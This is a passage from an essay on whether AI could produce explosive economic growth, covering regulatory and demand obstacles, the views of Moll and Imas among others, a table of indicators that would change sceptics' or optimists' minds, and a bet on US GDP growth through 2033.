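Governments could stop explosive growth by restricting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation one of the more serious obstacles, but think that blocking such growth permanently would take lasting cooperation between countries, even though each could gain by allowing it. Davidson expects AI to do most of the work in regulated professions while a qualified person gives the legal approval. That approval could become a bottleneck, just as checking AI's work limits the gains in offices. Many poor countries have had access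 to modern technology for decades without catching up, so bad or cautious government can hold back growth for a long time.

Explosive growth also requires demand for the output. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Ben Moll and Alex Imas list the conditions for double-digit growth. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy, people must keep spending heavily on what machines make, there must be customers and investors for the extra output, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of value, and AI must speed up research. Moll and Imas think at least some of these conditions will fail in the next 10 to 15 years. For instance, people may prefer a human teacher or musician. Weak demand is probably the least certain obstacle, because machine owners could spend their income on more machines, which count towards GDP. However, they would do so only if they expected buyers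 eventually.

Moll and Imas suggest guessing how rich people will be before guessing a growth rate. Becoming ten times richer in 15 years requires growth of 16.6 percent a year, while a more reasonable baseline of 4 to 5 percent would roughly double incomes over the same period. Even at 4.7 percent, a tenfold gain takes 50 years.

### What would change each side's mind

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists differ more in their starting beliefs than in their views on AI, and that they have stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to agree. Some observations should still change their views.

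| What to watch | Should move sceptics | Should move optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining human tasks that pass to machines each year | about 4 percent for several years | still under 2 percent, though AI can do most office tasks |
| Robots | do varied work unsupervised in homes and on building sites, for less than a worker costs | still do fixed tasks under supervision in the early 2030s |
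| Computing's share of national income | rises for years while computing gets cheaper | keeps falling, as it has since about 2000 |
| American growth | above 5 percent for several years | still 2 to 3 percent in the mid-2030s |

Computing's share of income may be the earliest evidence on this question. A lasting rise would mean that people were finding new uses for computing faster than its price fell, the opposite of what Jones and Tonetti's elasticity implies. Data-centre construction could also raise the share for a few years, so the test has to wait until construction slows.

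Moll and Imas have bet money on the last row. They win if American GDP per person grows by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win and still be wrong about the 2040s, when explosive growth builds up in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation. Optimists who expect robots by 2030 could be proved wrong sooner, because their forecast of 30 percent growth by 2040 requires factories to be producing capable robots in very large numbers by the early 2030s.
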